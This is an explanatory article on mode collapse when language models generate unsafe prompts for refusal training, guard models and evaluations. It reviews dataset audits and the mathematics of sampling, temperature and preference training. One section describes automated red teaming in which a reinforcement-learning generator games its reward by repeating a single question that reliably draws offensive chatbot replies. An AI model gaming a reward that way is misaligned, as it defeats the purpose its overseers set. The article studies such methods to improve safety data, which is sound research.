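# Mode collapse inside broad harm categories when language models generate safety prompts

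## What is mode collapse inside a harm category?

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model concentrates on a few of the many outputs that would fit its instructions. It matters for AI safety because developers ask large language models to write examples of prompts, or requests, that an AI system should refuse. Safety policies sort these prompts into broad harm categories such as fraud, weapons or cybercrime, and each category contains many subtypes. Fraud, for example, includes phishing, invoice fraud and charity fraud. If a developer asks a model for a thousand fraud prompts, several hundred may be about phishing and very few about charity fraud.

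### Why developers generate unsafe prompts

One use is refusal training, in which developers show a model unsafe prompts together with refusals so that it learns to decline similar requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this approach as a binary decision, based on the prompt, to either comply fully or refuse. The paper proposes training on the safety of the answer instead, which still requires prompts on dangerous subjects. The number of prompts can be modest. The default fine-tuning mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts from the public datasets WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF.

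Guard models usually need more training examples. A guard model is a separate classifier that runs alongside the main model and judges whether a prompt or response is unsafe. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, trained one for the gaming platform Roblox on more than 384,000 examples, with synthetic data as a major component. The corpus for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from Astroware AI, contains about 1.26 million prompts.

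Developers also need unsafe prompts to test finished models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, includes safety results for a set of 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that measure needless refusals. A test like this gives no information about a subtype that none of its prompts covers.

Safety prompts taken from real user messages can contain sensitive personal material, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) lists privacy among the constraints on choosing safety data. Existing datasets reflect the phrasing and labeling rules of whoever assembled them, which may not match a new developer's policy. Roblox's policy, for example, covers paid random items and soliciting donations. Nandwana and colleagues argue that reusing prompts from older datasets would have limited the variety of prompts for such platform-specific rules,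 so they had a model write new ones.

### What a basic pipeline does

In the simplest version, a developer writes a template with the name of a harm category, a short definition and an instruction to write a request that fits the category. A program sends the template hundreds or thousands of times to a language model, called the generator, and collects the replies. The developer then discards unusable replies and stores the rest under the category's name.

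Published pipelines add detail to the template. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) built a guard model at IBM, starting from a taxonomy of harms with 4 broad categories, 13 subcategories and a lowest level of fine-grained entries, or leaves. Their template names the subcategory and the leaf, adds a description, and asks for five "diverse requests". Nandwana and colleagues supply the category, the subcategory and the text of the policy. Other models then write responses to the generated prompts, and a further model labels each exchange as a violation or not.

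The calls are usually independent. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, drawing one at random, and repeating. Given the same template, it starts from the same probabilities each time, and it has no record of earlier calls unless the program puts their results into the new prompt. A thousand calls are therefore like a thousand rolls of one loaded die. The word "diverse" in the IBM template can influence the five requests within a reply, because the model's input includes the first four when it generates the fifth. Without earlier results in the prompt, the model can't use them to avoid repetition across calls.

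### Defining mode collapse

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, a value more common than those around it. Researchers first used "mode collapse" for generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator that could produce just a handful of similar pictures after training on a varied collection. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) applied the term to language models and described it as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns".

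One experiment in that post shows the idea with no dangerous content at all. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. OpenAI's base model davinci, which had learned only to predict text, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The instruction-following model text-davinci-002 put far more weight on 97. Every number in the range would have satisfied the request, so no single reply was wrong, and only the pattern across many replies showed a fault. (The post at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, then withdrew that attribution for this model. The causes are a separate matter.)

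In safety data, mode collapse means that a generator keeps producing the same few of the many unsafe prompts that would fit a harm category. Some unevenness is expected. A generator might produce more prompts about phishing than about charity fraud because phishing is a common crime and people write about it more. But a developer who wants a guard model to recognize every kind of fraud also needs examples of the rare kinds. How much concentration counts as collapse depends on the range of prompts the developer wanted.

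### Mode collapse and model collapse

The similar-sounding term "model collapse" refers to the decay of models that train repeatedly on model output, though its exact meaning is unsettled. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including growing error on real data, shrinking variance and the loss of rare cases. Another definition, in which parts of the real data vanish or blur together, is sometimes called mode collapse.

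A simple example from the same paper shows the mechanism. Someone estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from a sample of real numbers, draws a new sample of the same size from the estimated curve, discards the old sample, and repeats the process. Small sampling errors accumulate, so the variance shrinks toward zero and the mean drifts away from its starting point. The repeated resampling and re-estimation causes this decay, but the authors consider it unrealistic to assume that developers of leading AI models discard all earlier data.

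Mode collapse does not require a feedback loop, because a single generator can produce a narrow dataset without any further training. Some writers mix the terms "mode collapse" and "model collapse". *BARRED* (2026), a study of guard models trained only on synthetic data, uses "model collapse" for synthetic datasets that fail to capture the full variety of a task. A fix for one problem may not fix the other. Keeping real data in each training round addresses the feedback loop, but it does not make a generator write about topics it neglects, such as charity fraud.

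### Subtype, scenario and phrasing

A dataset of prompts may be varied in one respect and repetitive in another, so it helps to distinguish three levels of similarity.

- **Subtype:** the kind of harm. Phishing and charity fraud are different subtypes of fraud.
- **Scenario:** the situation around the harm, such as the people, the place and the pretext. Two phishing prompts may concern a bank's customers and a university's staff.
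- **Phrasing:** the wording and form of the request, including its opening, length and tone.

Harmless writing tasks offer a close parallel at each level. The choice of idea corresponds to the subtype, and its best-known case comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported two main clusters of answers, which compared time to a river and to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label the comparison in each of 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a sculptor in 18.4%, while 23 other comparisons appeared rarely. Some answers offered several metaphors. For harm categories, this correction suggests that a collapsed generator can still produce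 unusual answers, but very seldom does.

Language models often repeat scenarios when they write fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) takes its title from a lighthouse keeper named Elias, a stock figure in their stories. In safety data, *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) used 21 kinds of setting, from history to natural phenomena, to generate 8,400 narrative contexts, because similar instructions were expected to yield similar outputs. All of these contexts served a single harm category, hate speech, and their varied settings are little evidence that the harms varied too.

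The evidence on phrasing is the most extensive. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models, using requests that combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and were spread evenly over both. Every model still used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and models in the Ministral family opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a similar weakness in unsafe prompts, which tend to be clean in vocabulary and uniform in style when generated freely, but it gives no count to support this.

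A dataset can vary in its details and still miss subtypes of a harm category. The dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes from templates with slots that a generator fills in. Among harmful prompts based on the HarmBench benchmark, a slot received on average 4.80 different entities in 4.90 fills across the variants of one template, so the generator rarely repeated an entity. This shows variety of detail, but it doesn't show whether the templates themselves cover the subtypes of each category.

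### How equal category counts hide the problem

Developers often report how many prompts a dataset holds in each harm category, but these counts don't show how varied the prompts within a category are. A dataset with 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories would look balanced even if all 1,000 fraud prompts were about phishing.

The following example is invented, and its figures describe no actual model. Suppose that fraud has 20 subtypes and that each call to the generator returns one prompt about one of them, with these probabilities:

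| Fraud subtypes | Number of subtypes | Probability of each | Expected prompts of each in 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 1 | 0.30 | 300 |
| Invoice fraud | 1 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Romance scams | 1 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Insurance fraud, investment fraud and five others | 7 | 0.03 | 30 |
| Charity fraud, grant fraud and eight others | 10 | 0.004 | 4 |

The top three of the 20 subtypes account for 75% of the expected prompts, the middle seven for 21%, and the last ten for 4%. An even spread would give each subtype 50 prompts, but the expected number for charity fraud is four.

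Making more calls does not change these proportions. With 2,000 calls, the developer can expect 1,500 prompts about the three most common subtypes and eight about charity fraud. The rare subtypes gain a few examples, but most of the extra money goes toward more prompts about phishing, invoice fraud and romance scams.

Checking prompts one at a time will not expose the imbalance either, because each phishing prompt may be realistic, correctly labeled and plainly a case of fraud. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about mode collapse in reinforcement learning, where individual outputs score well and the failure shows only in properties of the whole distribution. A reviewer could approve all 1,000 fraud prompts individually and still miss that half the subtypes have almost no examples.

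Finer categories make the gap easier to see. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that earlier open guard models used roughly 9 to 14 flat categories, while its own policy has 2,940 subcategories, which serve as the units for generating data and tracking coverage. Someone must list the subtypes before they can be counted, and the count still doesn't show whether scenarios and phrasing are repeated.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

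A set of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs, so reading every pair to check for resemblance is impractical. Researchers therefore use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The model is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar embeddings, so the arrows for two prompts about false invoices should point in nearly the same direction even if the prompts share few words.

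Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such arrows. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so that only direction counts. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. With two numbers per text, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, which gives 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

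A high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that two answers share an idea. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among a model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that answers to the same query should be similar because they share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same query with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-query pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the models did repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated queries implied.

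The same caution applies to prompts within a harm category. A phishing prompt and a charity-fraud prompt from one template share a subject, a purpose and probably a tone, so their similarity may be high even though the subtypes differ. The figures above come from general queries and one embedding model, so they don't give a threshold for fraud. To set one, a developer would first have to measure the similarity of prompts that people agree describe different subtypes.

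## What evidence is there of collapse in safety datasets?

Several papers on synthetic safety data say that generators collapse, but fewer support this with counts. Most published counts measure repeated wording or near-identical prompts. Very few measure which subtypes appear within a harm category, so there is less evidence of missing subtypes than of repetitive prompts.

### Test questions written by a language model

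One of the earliest counts comes from research on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The question writer and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

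In the simplest method, the researchers gave the generator the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. To raise that rate, they tried showing the generator earlier questions, mostly ones that had drawn offensive replies, and fine-tuning it on the successful ones. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator more when the classifier was more confident that a reply was offensive.

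A generator trained with reinforcement learning can earn the highest reward by repeating a single question that reliably triggers an unwanted response from the chatbot. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model's word choices and tested three weights for it.

In the table below, Self-BLEU measures how closely a question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 other questions, so a higher score means more repetition. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

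| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompting with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
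| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Most of the loss of variety came when the penalty's weight fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later paper on automated red teaming, states that such training often reduces variety and cites follow-up work that added rewards for novelty.

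The same figures are evidence against the broader claim that model-generated questions are repetitive in general. Plain prompting produced slightly more varied questions than the paid testers wrote, on both measures, and severe repetition appeared only when training rewarded a single outcome. Gopher was a base model, whereas many later pipelines use instruction-following models. The questions were general conversation openers that belonged to no harm category, so they are weak evidence of how a generator would distribute its prompts among kinds of fraud.

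Perez and colleagues warned that a biased generator would favor some topics and groups of people. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions, partly to make sure that rarer topics and groups appeared at all. This approach is reasonable for testing, where one example may be enough to discover a failure, but it helps less with training data because the proportions matter.

### AART and the charge of mode collapse

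A year later, researchers at Google tried to build variety into the request itself. In *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), an instruction-following model listed dangerous activities, writing formats and world regions. A program then combined entries from the three lists and asked the model for prompts that fitted each combination. It made two calls per activity, each with three random formats and three random regions. The demonstration dataset contains 3,269 prompts.

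*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing pipeline, says that AART suffers from mode collapse because its instructions lack direction. It says the model kept choosing the same format or began many prompts with "how to get away with", but it gives no count. *HaloGuard 1.0* likewise asserts that coarse instructions lead to collapse.

Radharapu and colleagues reported the repeated opening themselves. They checked 120 prompts by hand and found that 85% used one of the requested formats sensibly. They described prompts beginning "how to get away with" as a common pattern among the failures. Their appendix prints 23 of the weak prompts, leaving out the most disturbing, and five of the 23 begin with that phrase.

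The generator may have copied the repeated words from its instruction, which, according to the appendix, asked for prompts about "committing or getting away with" each activity. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of a strong bias in the generator itself. It would still narrow a training set, but a developer could reduce it by rewording the instruction.

The AART paper also reports that how-to guides made up 5% of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. Five keywords (hate crimes, fraud, violence, murder and cockfighting) accounted for 31.6% of all mentions of dangerous activities. The full list had 70 entries, so any five would have accounted for about 7% if all had been mentioned equally often.

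Some of that concentration probably comes from how the keywords were counted. A prompt about credit card fraud can also count toward "fraud", a broader keyword listed separately. The program made the same number of calls for every activity, and 99.2% of the hand-checked prompts referred to the activity they were meant to cover. Five place names made up 53.4% of regional mentions, but this count has the same problem, because the list included whole continents as well as their parts, and "Europe" also occurs in "southern Europe".

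The list of activities is a clearer sign of narrowness. The researchers asked the model for 100 broad concepts and deliberately left its list unedited. Seven of the 70 entries in the published list begin with the word "drug", and both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings" appear. A list like this can direct more calls to one area before the generator has written any prompts.

### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

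AdvBench offers stronger evidence of repetition. This published set of 520 harmful requests comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The researchers wrote 50 examples by hand and used a model without safety training to generate the rest. Each time, the model saw five random handwritten examples and wrote ten new requests.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every request in AdvBench with every other. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-identical match, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no match.

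For comparison, Golchin and Wetter repeated the test on 520 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% were unique, a much larger share than in AdvBench. But Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) observe in *SORRY-Bench* that every AdvBench request is an imperative sentence. Some pairs above 0.85 may therefore describe different harms in similar language. Similar phrasing is a less likely explanation for the counts at 0.95 and 0.99.

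HarmBench, which people wrote, did much better on the same test. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, against 3.5% of an equally large sample of mathematics problems. This fits the idea that a generator repeats itself more than human authors do. With only one dataset of each kind, though, the difference could also come from how carefully the prompts were selected.

Golchin and Wetter also looked at the most frequent phrases in the two datasets combined. Common ones include "step-by-step" and "without getting caught", the latter close in meaning to AART's repeated opening. They did not count subtypes because they thought most dataset creators handle topic variety well.

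At least one earlier paper disagrees about AdvBench. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests (4.6%) contain the word "bomb", while none ask about creating biological weapons. In the paper's own benchmark, 7 of 783 requests (0.9%) contain the word. AdvBench is therefore close to what mode collapse would produce within a weapons category, where one familiar subtype recurs and a serious one is absent. However, counting one word is a crude measure, and the repetition may have come from the 50 handwritten examples that the generator imitated.

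These weaknesses can spread to later work. Golchin and Wetter describe AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for other safety datasets, and estimate that the two and their main derivatives have more than 5,700 citations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who test language models, found that participants who reused existing datasets often inherited whatever variety those datasets had. Some relied on AdvBench and on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, so those datasets' categories shaped which harms they considered.

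### Ten datasets sorted into 44 categories

Xie and colleagues wanted a test set with equal numbers of prompts for each kind of unsafe request, and first examined what earlier datasets contained. They merged the category lists of ten datasets, split vague headings such as "illegal activities", and had GPT-4 assign each prompt to a category. Four of the researchers reviewed the prompts that fit no category and revised the list until they agreed it needed no more changes. They ended up with 44 categories and 3,656 sorted prompts.

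An even split would have put about 83 prompts in each category. The datasets had more than that for system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and fewer for self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy. Fraud had roughly three times as many prompts as self-harm.

The new benchmark needed only ten prompts per category, but many categories had too few left after Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and low-quality prompts. Nine people wrote the missing prompts, sometimes with help from websites or AI tools. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones.

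This imbalance is only indirect evidence of mode collapse. Of the ten datasets, people wrote HarmBench by hand, a model generated AdvBench, and several others combine both methods. Human authors may have chosen fraud because it seemed common or important. The categories also differ in breadth, so there is no obvious reason to expect as many prompts about crimes involving animals as about all forms of fraud, scams and deception.

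More importantly, the mapping compares categories with one another, so it cannot show collapse within them. One of the 44 categories covers the illegal production of drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons, so it would hide the gap in AdvBench shown by the earlier word count.

A later comparison suggests that the imbalances depend heavily on which datasets one examines. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and identified six main harm categories. WildGuardMix emphasized self-harm and a GretelAI benchmark concentrated on privacy, two subjects that were scarce in the collection that Xie and colleagues studied. Like that study, this comparison concerns the balance between categories.

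### Audits within a single category

Few published audits examine variety within a single harm category, although researchers have counted repetition in poems and other general text on a much larger scale. Results for newer synthetic safety data are mixed. For example, the template-based prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model* rarely repeat an entity.

Builders who measure variety often score a dataset as a whole. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) presents a dataset for models that handle text and images, and compares it with others on Self-BLEU and a second score that reflects variety of meaning. Like equal category counts, whole-dataset scores can hide collapse within a category, because differences between categories improve the scores.

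*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) reports results by category for prompts that ask a model to create pictures. Sexual content scored lower than other categories on variety of meaning and sentence structure. However, when the reviewers tagged the prompts by theme, they found many themes within that category. The low score may therefore reflect similar language rather than a lack of subtypes.

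The most direct evidence comes from *HarmProfile*, for which Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 language models. Each text contains a safe and an unsafe answer as well as a request. For one subtype, hate aimed at protected groups, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash generate more than 5,000 texts and tracked how many new topics appeared. Radharapu and colleagues had raised this as an open question in 2023, asking whether generating more data keeps adding variety or reaches a limit.

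New topics appeared quickly at first but leveled off at about 3,000 texts, after which the model mostly recombined themes it had already used. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern with Grok-4.1-Fast and GLM-5.1. The plateau occurred even though the setup discouraged repetition. The generator had a log of earlier rounds, could not reuse a topic label, and received a reminder to change direction when a new text was too similar to an old one. A basic pipeline of independent calls has none of these aids.

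Ma and colleagues also pooled the topics from all 23 models, and no model covered more than half of them. But topics that only one or two models produced enlarge the pool and lower the other models' shares, and the number of topics depends on how finely the software divides the texts.

Other results in the same study look more favorable. Most models scored between 0.50 and 0.72 on a combined measure of variety, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a broad range of scenarios. More capable models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But the measure rescales each component between the lowest and highest values in the study, so it shows how models compare with one another, not how much of a harm category any of them covers. A model can also score well on one component and poorly on another. For example, GPT-5.4-Nano used highly varied wording but covered comparatively few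 topics.

To test whether a plateau meant that the generator had run out of things it could write about, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose 100 topics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not reached on its own, all within the same subtype of hate. When given these topics one by one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced acceptable texts for all 100. The automatic acceptance checks mainly covered format, labels and length, so they don't establish that every text was distinct in substance. Even so, the result suggests that the generator could write about many of the missing topics but did not do so unless it was given them.

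## Why does the generator keep returning to the same subtypes?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash could write about missing topics once it was given them, so inability explains little of the plateau that Ma and colleagues observed. A more likely cause is that some subtypes are more probable than others in the generator's output, and repeated calls sample from the same uneven distribution.

The effect of repeated calls is simple arithmetic and applies to any harm category. There is less direct evidence about why the probabilities are so uneven, because researchers have studied this with ordinary tasks such as stories, poems, summaries and mathematics. None of the training studies discussed below measured the variety of harm prompts. Some gaps may instead occur because generators refuse to write about certain subtypes.

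### What repeated calls leave out

Suppose that each call returns subtype *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. One call misses that subtype with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, and *n* independent calls all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities over all subtypes gives the expected number that have not yet appeared:

expected unseen subtypes after *n* calls = Σᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

In the invented fraud example, each of the ten rarest subtypes has a probability of 0.004. Any given one of them has a 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.67, chance of never appearing in 100 calls, so on average 6.7 of the ten will be missing. The seven middle subtypes add 0.3 to that average and the top three add almost nothing, so the developer can expect about 7 of the 20 subtypes to be missing after 100 prompts. The table compares this with a generator that gives every subtype the same probability.

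| Prompts generated | Unseen subtypes, uneven generator | Unseen subtypes, even generator | Expected charity-fraud prompts, uneven generator |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1.3 | less than 0.1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | less than 0.1 | 4 |

After 1,000 prompts, a developer who checks only whether each subtype appears will probably find all 20. But the dataset will have only about 4 prompts for each rare subtype, compared with about 300 for phishing. The developer would need 12,500 calls to get an expected 50 prompts about charity fraud, and about 9,400 of the results would concern phishing, invoice fraud or romance scams.

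Rarer subtypes take proportionally more calls to find. It takes about 750 calls to have a 95% chance of generating at least one charity-fraud prompt, and about 7,500 for a subtype one-tenth as common.

The same arithmetic can produce a plateau like the one Ma and colleagues observed, because common topics appear early and each remaining topic takes many more calls to appear. The arithmetic fits their test only loosely, since the calls were not independent.

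### Why a higher temperature changes the wording first

Developers often try to make output more varied by raising the temperature. At temperature *T*, the program raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which makes unlikely choices more likely.

Suppose a single draw decided the subtype in the fraud example. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would lower phishing's share from 30% to 21% and raise charity fraud's from 0.4% to 1.2%. The developer could then expect 12 charity-fraud prompts in 1,000, up from 4 but still far below the 50 that an even spread would give.

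Sampling temperature affects every word the generator draws, including the few that usually determine the subtype. A 40-word request involves dozens of draws, many of them between near-synonyms with similar probabilities, so the wording varies easily. But if the generator strongly favors phishing when it draws the words that determine the subtype, a moderate temperature seldom changes the subtype. A temperature high enough to even out the subtypes would also make irrelevant or garbled words more likely in the rest of the prompt.

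It helps to write the probability of a prompt as a sum over subtypes:

P(prompt) = Σ P(subtype) × P(prompt | subtype)

The first factor determines what the prompt is about, and the second determines how the generator words it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for general text. Raising the temperature tends to add variety mostly in the wording.

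Experiments on ordinary writing support this. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models still gave answers with similar meanings at high temperatures in tasks such as story completion. They also found that chat templates, the fixed markers of where each speaker's turn begins, substantially narrowed the output. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Across that range, asking for several poems with their probabilities gave a better balance of variety and quality than asking for one poem at a time.

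### Raters who prefer familiar text

A base model assigns uneven probabilities to subtypes because people write about some kinds of fraud much more than others. Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training exaggerates this unevenness because human raters prefer familiar text. They call this preference "typicality bias." It fits psychological findings that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

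In one common form of post-training, raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

Here *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is its probability under the base model, and ε(*x*) is a noise term that depends only on the request. The weight α measures typicality bias. If α is positive, then of two equally useful answers, the one more probable under the base model earns a higher reward.

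Training does not maximize this reward alone. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the quantity to maximize is

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires *r* − β log(π* / π_ref) to be the same for every answer, and therefore

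π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into a power of π_ref, since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer and cancels. The result is

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / β)

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever α is positive. Applying a temperature below 1 to whole answers would have the same effect.

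For example, suppose three equally useful answers have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each probability is raised to the power of 1.5, a value chosen for illustration. The results are about 0.465, 0.164 and 0.032. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the least likely answer becomes about half as likely as before.

The effect on a long list of subtypes can be larger. If the fraud table gave a base model's probabilities, raising them to the same power would increase the top three subtypes' share of the output from 75% to 91%. In 1,000 prompts, the expected number about charity fraud would fall from 4 to 0.6, and the expected number of subtypes that never appear would rise from 0.2 to about 5.5.

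This calculation treats each subtype as one answer, but the derivation applies to complete texts. The calculation still holds if every subtype covers the same number of equally likely texts. But if phishing, which is 75 times as likely as charity fraud in the example, also covered 75 times as many texts, each text would have the same probability, and raising the probabilities to a power would change nothing. Typicality bias therefore favors stock phrasings more directly than it favors common subtypes.

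#### Evidence for the bias

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical answer, meaning the one more probable under a base model, also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

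They also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in more than half of the pairs, by a margin of 4 to 12 percentage points. This test is weaker because it didn't control for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, which suggests that the pattern persists when a model replaces human raters.

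Even in the HelpSteer test, the two answers could differ in clarity or completeness, which raters may reasonably reward. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula for the power, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, a short piece of text, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The value of 1.5 is therefore only an illustration.

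Another of their experiments shows that typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because most of the drop in variety came before any training on preferences. They had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, write poems, and scored variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. Under a direct request, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

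### Why the training objective has narrow targets

Using the same formula for the optimum, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even without any bias in the ratings. They ask what the model would look like if training succeeded perfectly. For two answers with rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the formula gives

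log(π*₁ / π*₂) = log(π_ref,₁ / π_ref,₂) + (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / β

Suppose first that the base model gives both answers the same probability. A difference in reward then produces an exponential difference in probability. With β at 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer that scores 0.1 higher becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. Even slight differences in reward therefore leave one answer with almost all the probability.

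If the rewards are equal, the second term disappears and the answers keep the ratio they had in the base model. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. A subtype that was 75 times as likely as another in the base model would stay that way at any value of β. This preserves an existing imbalance without adding to it, but GX-Chen and colleagues still count it as a failure because they think a varied model should give all high-reward answers high probability.

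When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, the penalty strength β determines which one dominates. In one simulation, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the preference switches to the less familiar answer when β falls below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. The weaker penalty helped the less familiar answer because its reward was higher.

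Typicality bias is one kind of reward difference in this formula. If the rewards differ only by α times the difference in log-probability, the right-hand side becomes the original log ratio multiplied by 1 + α/β, the power derived above. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a small bias in ratings can have a large effect when β is low.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. Spreading answers over several equally good options does not raise a model's average reward. In this account, the KL penalty opposes the collapse, although the title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues could suggest that the penalty is the cause. The red-teaming experiment by Perez and colleagues fits this view, since their generator's questions became much more repetitive as the penalty weakened.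 That experiment is the closest of these results to safety data, although its questions belonged to no harm category.

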